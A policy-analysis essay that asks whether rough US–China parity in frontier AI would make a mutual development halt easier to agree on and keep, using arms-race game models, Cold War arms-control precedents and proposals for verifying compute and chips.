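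These results count against the idea that parity makes rivals cautious, but they are less damaging to the case for a truce. In both models, the countries choose only how carefully to race and cannot propose to stop. When a slight advantage always wins, equal rivals cut safety until each expects the same payoff as in a disaster, so any truce that is better than a disaster would be better than racing. A country with a large lead can race safely and would want much more in return for stopping. Parity raises both the value of an agreement and the danger of failing to reach one.

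Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements for especially dangerous races. They add that keeping capabilities secret can make a race less dangerous but can also prevent the trust an agreement needs. Published test scores may therefore make the US–China race more dangerous while helping both governments see that they could lose.

The effect of a narrow gap also depends on how hostile the rivals are. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper on risky technology races, a follower facing a moderately hostile rival avoids risky technology unless it catches up. As in the other models, the danger comes at parity. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model in which a wider gap raises the risk when the rivals are bitterly hostile, so a large American lead is not necessarily safer.

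### Who would refuse the terms?

The truce in the example is a draw, but a halt between unequal countries would keep one of them in second place. Suppose such a halt is worth +0.4 to the United States and −0.4 to China. If the United States has a 70 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth 0.1 to it and −1.1 to China, so both prefer the halt. The United States would have refused a draw at those odds, so preserving its lead can persuade a leader to accept a halt.

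A capability gap can also make the follower less willing to stop, especially if it is catching up. If China thinks it has an even chance of winning, racing is worth −0.5 to it, and it would reject any halt it valued at less than that. The closer the follower believes it is, the less inequality it will accept. A freeze that left China four to eight months behind might hurt it little if existing models gave neither side a decisive advantage, but a great deal if the latest American models gave the US one.

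Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a pause that preserves the countries' relative positions in this way. If both countries pause, the leader is as likely to develop superintelligence first as if both had raced. If only one races, its chance of winning rises, but winning then carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The table applies their equations to a winner-takes-all race with moderate uncertainty about the technology, where a safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 0.

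| Cost of catastrophe | Equal rivals | Leader has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | both race | leader pauses, follower races |
| 1 | both pause or both race | leader pauses, follower races |
| 2.5 | both pause | both pause |

Here, when the gap is large, the leader is willing to pause because it still expects to win, but the follower refuses. At a 90 per cent gap, the follower will join a pause only if the harm from catastrophe is at least 2.2, while at parity about 0.8 is enough for both countries. This is good support for the bargain argument. But in the top row, where both governments think catastrophe would do fairly little harm, parity leads both countries to race instead of just one. Agreement is also uncertain in the middle row, where equal rivals could both pause or both race, because each would pause only if it expected the other to.

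Some agreements work only if one rival is ahead. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager study a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that when the prize for being first is large, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A follower that is very close would rather try to overtake, and a leader that is far ahead sees no need to share. The follower gives up more under this pact than it would under a mutual halt, because the leader keeps pursuing the prize. Equal rivals might reject the pact but accept a halt that bound them both.

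A leader could let the follower catch up before they both slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find this pattern in a model of two AI companies, which they think might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and a disaster becomes possible once the more capable company gets ahead of that research. In their "pacing equilibrium", the follower races until it catches up, and then both companies advance no faster than safety research does. If safety research is too far behind, the leader keeps racing.

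At low levels of risk, the two companies race even from a tie, and at high levels constant racing is no longer stable. In between, both racing and pacing are stable, and what each company does depends on what it expects the other to do. In one example, a leader that slows down for a rival that will never hold back earns 0.340 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.345 if it races from the start. The same slowdown can earn more than racing if the rival will hold back once it is level. An American government that followed this strategy would have to give up its whole lead before it found out whether its rival would hold back.

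## Did past arms agreements depend on equal strength?

Countries have signed arms agreements that kept them weaker than their rivals, and equals have sometimes failed to agree. But two famous cases fit the idea that rivals bargain more easily when they are equally strong. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic weapons, the Soviet Union rejected a plan to control them. The two countries froze their missile forces in 1972, as the Soviet Union drew level.

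| Case | Balance of strength | Terms | Means of checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Britain and US level, Japan weaker | Large warships in the ratio 5:5:3 | Spies and newspapers | Held until the mid-1930s |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American monopoly | International control of atomic energy | Inspections | Soviet refusal |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | US well ahead | No nuclear tests except underground | Each side's own detectors | Testing continued underground |
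| Missile freeze proposal, 1964 | US well ahead | No increase in missiles or bombers | Inspections | No agreement |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | US had already stopped | Complete ban | None | Secret Soviet programme |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Roughly level | Freeze on missile launchers, limits on missile defences | Satellites | Launchers stayed level, warheads multiplied |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Roughly level | No land-based intermediate-range missiles | Satellites and inspections | Both sides destroyed their missiles |

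### The atomic monopoly and the missile freeze

On 14 June 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to run the dangerous parts of the atomic industry and inspect the rest. Under the plan, named after the American delegate Bernard Baruch, the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and abandon its bomb project while America was still armed. The Soviet Union declined to endorse the plan that December and tested a bomb in 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a RAND study that found the Soviets saw the plan as an unfair attempt to preserve American dominance.

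The American nuclear monopoly was probably not the only obstacle to the Baruch Plan. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) finds that both the United States and the Soviet Union thought from the start of the Cold War that inspections were necessary but dangerous. The Soviet Union accepted no agreement with inspections on its own territory until the late 1980s, long after it had reached parity. It might well have refused Baruch's inspectors even if it had already built the bomb.

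Comparing 1964 with 1972 is more informative because the two proposals were so similar. In 1964 the United States suggested freezing missiles, bombers and missile defences at their existing levels. The Soviet Union had good reason to refuse, because it had far fewer long-range missiles and would have stayed behind. By 1972 it had more missile silos than the United States, and in SALT I, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the two countries agreed to freeze the number of launchers for five years. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, concludes that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up.

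But the means of checking compliance had changed too. The 1964 proposal relied on inspections that neither government really wanted, while SALT I relied on satellites. According to NTI, each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them, and could withdraw with six months' notice. Coe and Vaynman think the satellites made the agreement possible. The terms support this view, since the negotiators chose to limit silos, which satellites could see, rather than the missiles inside them, which satellites could not. Coe and Vaynman also acknowledge that the Soviet Union objected in 1964 to being frozen in second place. Parity and good satellites arrived within the same eight years, so we can't tell from this comparison which mattered more.

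SALT I also set unequal limits. It allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 silos for intercontinental missiles and the United States 1,054, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. It did not limit bombers or warheads, and the United States led in both, according to FAS. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) warned that critics would say the agreement "ratifies not parity but Soviet superiority". Parity in 1972 was a judgement that the two sides' different advantages roughly cancelled out. Washington and Beijing would have to make a similar judgement about American chips and Chinese factories.

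The United States kept the SALT agreement from limiting its lead in warheads, which made the agreement much weaker. The talks were due to open in autumn 1968 but began a year later. During the delay, the United States successfully tested missiles that could each carry several warheads, five years ahead of the Soviet Union. According to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*, the negotiators therefore put no limit on these missiles, and the number of warheads kept growing. This fits the bargain argument, in which a country has little reason to stop where it is winning. It also shows how a year's delay can keep a technology out of an agreement.

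The two countries signed the ABM Treaty, which limited defences against ballistic missiles, on the same day as the launcher freeze. The Soviet Union already had a small system around Moscow, and the United States was building defences at two missile sites. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that the Nixon administration wanted the treaty for disarmament, stability and American advantage at once. Two countries can accept equal limits while each hopes to gain an edge from them.

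### Agreements between unequal powers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty didn't need inspectors, because these ships took years to build and spies could easily spot them. Coe and Vaynman quote a history by Kaufman, which says American officials considered the ships "easy to count and difficult to hide".

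In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three fifths of the American tonnage partly because the United States had a much larger economy and could have outbuilt it by a wider margin without a treaty. The treaty also barred new American fortifications across much of the western Pacific, which made a smaller Japanese fleet stronger close to home. In 1934 Japan demanded equality, failed to get it and announced that it would leave.

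The United States was also well ahead in nuclear weapons when it signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty with the Soviet Union and Britain in 1963. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It left out underground tests because the United States wanted more inspections than the Soviet Union would accept. Both countries went on developing weapons, so the treaty shows that a follower may accept a limit that doesn't stop it from catching up, but it is weak evidence that a follower would accept a halt.

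The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was even more unequal. It let five countries keep nuclear weapons while the other members gave up the right to them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of talks on disarmament. The RAND study contrasts the treaty's relative success with the Baruch Plan's failure. But most countries that gave up the right to nuclear weapons had no realistic prospect of matching the superpowers, so they are a poor model for China.

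In several of these cases, each side's decision depended on where it expected to end up without an agreement. In 1922, Japan had reason to expect to fall further behind. In 1946 and 1964, the Soviet Union could expect to catch up, and it later did. In 1972, the United States accepted fewer silos than the Soviet Union, because it had not added a missile for five years and the Soviet Union was still building. China's leaders are in a similar position to the Soviet Union in 1964 if they expect to close their lag of four to eight months soon, and are more like Japan in 1922 if they expect chip controls to widen it.

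Ferguson thinks China should negotiate now because being behind leaves it vulnerable to pre-emptive American action. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) also thinks China would benefit from a general slowdown, but its reason is that China could try to speed up while everyone else slowed down. Under either argument, a country that is behind has a reason to sign an agreement, but it has a reason to comply only under Ferguson's.

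### When the United States stopped alone

The closest precedent for a unilateral halt is President Nixon's decision on biological weapons. In November 1969 he announced that the United States would give them up, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He did not make this conditional on the Soviet Union doing the same. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections.

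The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it only in 1992. Ken Alibek, who had helped to run it, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and assumed that the American programme was continuing in secret. If a country stops alone and doesn't let its rival check, the rival may therefore not believe that it has stopped.

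The United States probably lost little when Nixon gave up its biological weapons. Such weapons are slow and unpredictable in war, and the country still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet Union never used its germ weapons against the United States, and it could hardly threaten anyone with weapons it denied having. But the United States lost the ability to retaliate in kind, and for about two decades its government badly underestimated the size of the Soviet threat. If the two countries had gone to war, Nixon's decision might look much worse.

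For AI, this case supports one premise of the race argument, that a rival may carry on after the United States stops. The Soviet Union did so even after promising to stop. But the case is weak evidence that stopping unilaterally would be disastrous, because biological weapons never gave the Soviet Union a decisive advantage. An American halt on AI would be far more dangerous than Nixon's halt was if a small lead in frontier AI would give China such an advantage. Otherwise, the United States could stop without disaster even at parity.

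Two historians cited by Coe and Vaynman conclude that in 1991, after the Soviet programme had come to light, the United States still opposed stronger monitoring of the convention, mainly to protect its own research on defence against germ weapons. War on the Rocks adds that later talks on inspections also ran into disputes over commercial secrets and export controls. American officials worried about what foreign inspectors would learn, even though the United States had been the victim of the cheating.

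### Why arms control is rare

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often be able to save money by agreeing to limit them. They rarely do, and the usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete, because a country could prove its compliance by letting inspectors look wherever they liked. But the inspectors would also see things that the country keeps secret for its security. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security, and they find it in arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

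Iraq is their starkest example. By 1996 it had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that guarded him, so thorough inspections would have exposed how to overthrow him. The CIA had reportedly used earlier inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

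Coe and Vaynman's model shows how much openness an agreement needs. In each period a country can try to arm secretly at a cost *k*, and it succeeds with probability λ (lambda). Success would bring it a gain of *W*. If the other side finds out, the cheat loses the benefits of the agreement, which are worth up to *S*. The other side finds out if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons are then obvious. It detects a failed attempt with probability τ (tau). Ignoring the discount for delay, the agreement can hold if:

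[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λW − k

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *S* is 10, *W* is 30 and *k* is 1. If a secret attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, monitoring must catch at least 11 per cent of failed attempts. At a 20 per cent chance, it must catch about 38 per cent. The faster a country could gain from cheating, the more closely the other side has to watch it.

There is also a maximum level of openness, beyond which the monitoring country learns so much about its rival that it would do better to exploit the information than to keep the agreement. An agreement that needs inspections is possible only if the openness they require is below this maximum. Equal strength is not a condition. Coe and Vaynman argue that even a government that believes it is superior should prefer to secure that superiority cheaply through an agreement.

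The INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles suggests that agreement depended on more than equal strength. The United States and the Soviet Union were roughly level throughout, yet the talks failed in 1983 and succeeded in 1987. In the first round, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but later decided that it could not accept them in its own factories. In the second, it proposed a sensor at the exit of one Soviet factory. The sensor could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones, and each side came to see the risk of inspection as small.

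Politics had also changed by then, since Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985. According to the New Books Network, Vaynman's own 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that political changes such as new leaders can make arms control possible. Safer inspections were therefore probably only part of the explanation, but neither they nor the political change required a shift in the balance of strength.

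### Does parity make openness safer?

Parity could make the trade-off worse because an agreement would need more monitoring when a close rival can take the lead sooner by advancing in secret. In Gan's model, deterring a follower that is six months behind takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring if the follower has as much compute as the leader. The real difficulty could be greater, because Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, and more intrusive monitoring can also reveal more secrets.

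Parity could also ease the trade-off, because each side would have less to hide. A country that is ahead fears that inspectors will steal its methods. In 1951 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research, because the Soviets knew so little about American work. A weaker country fears exposing its weakness. In the early 1930s Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how depleted its stocks of war material were. Equals have less reason for either fear, but even a small theft could put one of them ahead.

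An AI leader that is a year ahead has more to lose from inspections than one that is a month ahead, but it also has longer to respond to cheating. It is hard to say which effect is larger, and how open each society is may matter more than either. Coe and Vaynman expect open countries to reach agreements with each other more easily, because each can learn a good deal about the other without inspections. China's government would be just as secretive at parity as it is now.

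### Counting silos and measuring models

The National Institute for Public Policy argues that applying "count-and-cap" verification to AI is a category error, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapons. The history of air power supports this objection, since AI resembles the aircraft of the interwar years more than it resembles battleships. Governments failed to agree on limits for air forces between the world wars, partly because factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to military ones.

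Civilian and military uses are also hard to tell apart in biotechnology. War on the Rocks, drawing on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, notes that missile silos are large and distinctive, while a fermenter could be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe add that governments don't want to lose valuable civilian uses of a technology when they limit its military ones. AI is also dual-use, since a single training run may produce a model that helps both doctors and hackers.

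However, SALT I also relied on an indirect measure. The two governments cared most about limiting destructive power, but they counted silos because satellites could see them. Governments could similarly limit large AI data centres, whose locations intelligence agencies probably already know, according to Scher and colleagues. But both countries weakened the SALT I limits after 1972 by putting more warheads on each missile, and better algorithms would weaken a limit on chips in much the same way.

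AI also changes faster than missile forces did. The SALT I talks lasted thirty months, from November 1969 to May 1972, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. That is roughly four to seven times the measured Chinese lag. If talks on AI took as long, the balance of strength could change several times before anyone signed.

Stopping would also save less money than limiting battleships did. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, rivals gain from an agreement mainly by avoiding the costs of arming and conflict. Frontier models bring in revenue, unlike battleships, and a halt would give up some of what future models could earn. The benefits of an agreement, *S* in the formula, might therefore be small unless both governments believed that the race was dangerous.

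### When equal strength mattered

Arms control did not require parity, since Japan and the Soviet Union both signed agreements while they were behind. Parity does not explain the INF Treaty, because the two sides were about equal both when the talks failed and when they succeeded. It probably helped with SALT I, which froze forces at their existing levels. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind.

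SALT I is probably the best guide to a halt in frontier AI, because it was also a freeze. It suggests that China would accept a halt more easily if it were almost level with the United States than if it were four to eight months behind. But SALT I balanced a Soviet lead in silos against an American lead in warheads, and Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because the Washington Naval Treaty kept American bases at a distance. The United States could offer China something in return for accepting second place, such as access to chips for running existing models. If China expected to catch up within the year, the offer would have to be generous.

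## Would equal rivals keep an agreement to stop?

A country that had agreed to a mutual halt could still attempt a breakout, a secret advance while the other side stands still. If the other side found out soon enough, it could restart its own programme before losing much. The time it has to do this is its response window. In the second half of *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan estimates this window and works out how long an agreement could last. Near equals need more monitoring than a clear leader and follower, and their agreement ends sooner.

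### The temptation to cheat

In Gan's game, each government chooses whether to pause or to advance in secret. Both countries have the same payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each government values survival at 1 and full strategic control at a further 4. They share control equally if both pause or both race, but a government that advances alone gets full control. Developing AI lowers a government's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. A government that advances alone can therefore expect a payoff of 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2, while the one that keeps pausing can expect 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

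Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets a higher payoff by advancing, whether its rival stops (3.2 against 2.5) or advances (1.0 against 0.6). Both therefore advance, and each gets 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would get if both stopped.

### What monitoring has to achieve

Monitoring can change this because a country that discovers a breakout in time can restart. Restarting gives it 1.0 instead of the 0.6 it would get by waiting, so the threat to restart is credible. The country that cheated then also gets 1.0, instead of 3.2.

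Cheating is therefore worth 3.2 if it goes undiscovered and 1.0 if it is discovered, while keeping the agreement is worth 2.5. The two choices are equally attractive when the chance of discovery is 32 per cent, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5. Gan assumes that inspectors would discover a breakout at random, at an average rate of *m* times a month. Over a response window of *w* months, the chance of discovery is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For this to reach 32 per cent, *m* must be at least 0.383 / *w*.

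If the follower needs 12 months to catch up and the leader can restart immediately, the leader's response window is 12 months and *m* must be at least 0.032. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout. Monitoring this slow can still deter cheating because the cheater has a lot to lose.

Each country must also gain more from the halt than it loses from monitoring. A mutual halt is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, and Gan assumes that monitoring at rate *m* reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*. Neither country will therefore accept a rate above 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056.

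The two limits are equal when 0.383 / *w* is 0.056, at a window of 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the burden of enough monitoring to deter a breakout would exceed the benefit of the agreement.

This is a low standard of safety, because at the minimum rate of monitoring a country that tried a breakout would succeed 68 per cent of the time. A government that wanted a 90 per cent chance of detecting one would need six times as much monitoring, and would lose 5.2 from that monitoring to keep an agreement that gains it 1.5. Gan's agreement therefore suits governments that trust each other to calculate correctly whether a breakout is worthwhile, and a nervous defence ministry might refuse it.

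### Why the window shrinks

During the halt nobody develops better models, but companies keep buying chips. With compute doubling every six months, a breakout in month 24 would start from the same models as one on the first day, but with 16 times as much compute. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, the cheat's own research would run four times as fast.

| Months into the halt | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (discoveries per month) | Value of the halt after paying for monitoring |
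|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so both countries prefer the halt until the value in the last column falls below 1.0, at month 18.9. The gap between their models is still the same as on the first day, so anyone judging the agreement by test scores would see no reason for it to fail.

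Small changes in the assumptions move the date a lot. The agreement would last until month 14.8 if the leader needed one month to restart, and until month 10.9 if it needed two. It would also end at month 10.9 if compute doubled every three months. This is a serious problem for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US–China agreement, which includes a five-year pause from 2035 to 2040.

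### What happens when the rivals are closer

Gan first moves the follower closer to the leader in compute but keeps it six months behind in capability. This shortens catch-up times, so the agreement ends sooner.

| Follower's progress from diffusion (%) | Follower's compute (% of the leader's) | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Agreement can last until month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1.7 | 12.0 | 18.9 |
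| 61 | 7 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41 | 18 | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 50 | 6.0 | cannot start |
| 0 | 100 | 4.4 | cannot start |

The top row is Gan's baseline. Parrack estimates Chinese compute at about a ninth of the American total. That falls between the second and third rows, which suggests an agreement of only about six months.

If the follower copied nothing from the leader, an agreement could start only when the follower was at least 11.6 months behind with equal compute, 7.3 months behind with half the leader's compute, or 4.9 months behind with a quarter. China's measured lag of four to eight months would be too short if the two countries had equal compute, but might be long enough if China had a quarter of America's.

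When the two countries are equal in capability as well, any secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once. The cheat's lead may still be too small to matter, so Gan asks how large it must be to become decisive, measured in months of progress at full speed. At the baseline cost of monitoring, the answer determines how long the agreement can last:

| Lead that would be decisive (months) | Agreement can last until month |
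|---|---|
| 6 | cannot start |
| 9 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 12.4 |
| 18 | 22.8 |

Nobody knows which row is right. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI will not overturn nuclear deterrence. A country could not test a disarming first strike in advance, and its target could use decoys, isolate its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. If Fearon is right, even an 18-month lead might not be decisive in war, and equal rivals could keep an agreement for much longer than Gan's lower figures suggest. They would also have less to fear from each other in a race.

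### How to make an agreement last longer

Cheaper monitoring helps near equals most. Halving its cost would cut the shortest workable window from 6.89 months to 3.45. A follower with equal compute and a six-month lag needs 4.4 months to catch up, so an agreement would become possible, and by Gan's equations it would last about five months. Two completely equal countries could keep an agreement for about eleven months even if a six-month lead was decisive. But doubling the cost of monitoring would rule out an agreement even in the baseline.

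The countries could also agree to do the same amount of safety research. In the baseline the follower does less, and matching the leader would cut the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month halt by about a third. Gan applies that cut to the 10 per cent risk in the game, which makes the halt more valuable and extends it from month 18.9 to month 25.5. The gain remains if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by as much as 27 per cent. But two countries that already did equal safety research would gain nothing from this term, so it is less useful at parity than in Gan's example.

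Much faster detection might be possible. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that if countries could check compliance almost in real time, one that cheated could not build a large lead before the other side noticed. A breakout would then have to succeed within hours.

Gan also assumes that the cheating side can run its whole research programme in secret. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the two countries could locate at least 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The project thinks a covert programme using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

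By Gan's equations, a follower with equal compute and a six-month lag would need about three and a half years to catch up, instead of 4.4 months, if it could use only 1.5 per cent of its chips, could not add to them and copied nothing. Equal compute matters much less if neither side can use most of its chips without the other knowing.

A government could still break the agreement openly by taking over its declared data centres. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a race after a failed agreement might start with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. Plan A would therefore destroy data centres built since the agreement began, using kill switches that the rival controls, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In Gan's model, destroying them would undo the effect of compute growth on the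 response window. Each government would also have to let its rival disable some of its most valuable infrastructure, which seems a lot to ask.

Destroying the new chips would not fully restore the original window. Under Plan A, companies would publish new algorithms, including some that the agreement forbade them to use. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that a country that broke the agreement could apply all of these at once, so the race that followed could be faster and more dangerous than one without any agreement. Gan's model leaves this out, so its windows may be too long.

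A notice period would make an open exit less dangerous by giving the other signatories time to prepare. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months, about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. But Finke expects that without kill switches, governments would comply mainly to protect their reputations, and a government willing to cheat might not wait out its notice.

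### How much to trust the dates

Gan acknowledges that there is no evidence for the values assigned to survival and control, and the dates depend heavily on them. The baseline agreement would last until about month 30 if full control were worth 3 instead of 4, and until about month 14 if it were worth 5. At a value of 3, two completely equal countries could keep an agreement for about five months even if a six-month lead were decisive. The claim that a decisive six-month lead always prevents an agreement therefore holds only for Gan's chosen payoffs and monitoring cost. The finding that growing compute shortens the window is much more secure.

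The response to a breakout also depends on how dangerous a race would be. In the catastrophe model from the first half of Gan's paper, a race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the governments believed this, the leader would rather fall behind than restart, so no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race would be safe enough to make the leader's threat to restart credible, and the agreement could hold from then until month 10.4. In a milder version, with a 28 per cent risk, the threat is credible from the start, but the agreement is worth so little that it ends almost immediately. The baseline date of 18.9 months comes from a risk between these two.

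Gan analyses one review period at a time. In that analysis, a country that starts to cheat cannot stop and hide again, and its rival cannot punish it in later periods. Real governments would deal with each other repeatedly, and the prospect of future cooperation could make them more willing to comply, though false alarms could make them less so. A known end date might also weaken the agreement in its last months, when, as Finke notes, companies could prepare for faster development.

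Even when monitoring is adequate and both countries can afford it, they may race, because advancing is each country's best choice if it expects the other to advance. An agreement could hold if Gan's two conditions are met, but each government would still need some reason to expect the other to comply.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that verification can prevent a race early in development but cause a sprint near the end. A country that sees its rival about to deploy a decisive AI may deploy an unsafe one first, because it expects to lose everything otherwise. The paper suggests that the countries share the gains to make coming second less bad. A halt well below the level of a decisive AI would avoid the problem until development restarted, but a halt just short of that level might not.

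### Threats and sabotage

In Gan's game, a cheat that gets caught has to race but suffers no further penalty. A harsher response would deter cheating with less monitoring. If discovery left the cheat with 0 instead of 1.0, a 22 per cent chance of discovery would be enough, and the shortest workable window would fall to 4.4 months.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed such a threat in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under their scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a country that tried to dominate AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. The threat alone might persuade countries to avoid provocative projects.

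*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that this would work. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as an example of a red line, but by then a rival might have very little time to respond. Sabotage would also probably only delay a project, because developers can restore an earlier version of a damaged model. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at advanced chip production or large concentrations of compute, which would make the scheme much more like a halt.

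Delay is more useful when an agreement already exists. Sabotage that set a secret project back three months would give the other side three more months to restart its own work. So MIRI's objection, though strong against sabotage as a substitute for an agreement, is weaker against sabotage used to enforce one.

False alarms are a more serious problem at parity, because near equals would have less time to check before they acted. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials, and that a government could also mistake ordinary chip purchases for a breakout. If each side thought the other was about to attack its data centres, each would have a reason to attack first. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller adds that covert sabotage can be hard to attribute, which weakens any threat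 to retaliate.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that powerful states would be inclined to sabotage threatening projects anyway, and that the right safeguards could turn this impulse into stable deterrence. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient so that the first-mover advantage is less frightening. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint for the same purpose. In Gan's model, equal rivals could keep an agreement for longer if resilience meant that a country needed a longer lead to dominate its rival.

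### Wanting an agreement and being able to keep it

Gan's results are consistent with the bargain argument, because equal rivals can have both more to gain from stopping and less time to respond if one of them cheats. Their agreement lasts only if the gain is large enough to justify the extra monitoring.

Gan's payoffs leave out the fear of defeat. If each government counted defeat as an extra loss of 1.5, a race between equals would be worth 0.55 instead of 1.0, and the gain from a halt would rise from 1.5 to 1.95. The shortest workable window would fall to about 4.2 months. Two completely equal countries could then keep an agreement for about seven months even if a six-month lead was decisive, whereas under Gan's own payoffs they could not start one.

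Fear of catastrophe also makes a halt more attractive, but it is less helpful than fear of defeat because it can make a country unwilling to restart the race after its rival cheats. Fear of defeat makes the country more willing to restart, because waiting would mean certain defeat if the rival's AI worked.

An agreement can also last longer when both sides expect equal shares of control after a race. If the leader instead expected 60 per cent and the follower 40 per cent, the follower would gain less from the agreement and have more reason to cheat. The baseline agreement would end at month 2.9 instead of month 18.9.

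The United States and China could have equal AI capability but very different amounts of compute. If China had a ninth of America's compute, it would need about 14 months to gain a six-month lead by breaking the agreement, while the United States would need only six months. At Gan's baseline cost, only China's breakout would be slow enough to deter. At parity in capability, the country with more chips would therefore need closer watching, although most of the American debate is about whether China would cheat.

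## Could each side check that the other had stopped?

Inspectors could begin checking a halt within a year, using cameras, visits to data centres and registers of chips, if both governments let them in. It would be much harder to prove that neither country was running a few thousand chips elsewhere. This difficulty matters more now because Chinese companies have trained strong models on amounts of compute that a government could hide.

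### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, divide verification into finding AI chips and determining what those chips are computing. They assume that the violator is a government willing to spend billions of dollars to cheat, so a method that would catch only a careless company is not enough.

Counting chips needs little new technology. Each country would declare its AI data centres and list the chips inside, and foreign inspectors would check a sample. Cameras and exit checks would then show whether anyone removed chips.

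Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. A cluster of 5,000 Nvidia H100s draws about 6 megawatts, and some 500 data centres around the world already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. Most data centres contain no AI chips, so a hidden cluster would not stand out. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones. The approach is weakest for the millions of chips that companies already own, because there seems to be no central record of where they went.

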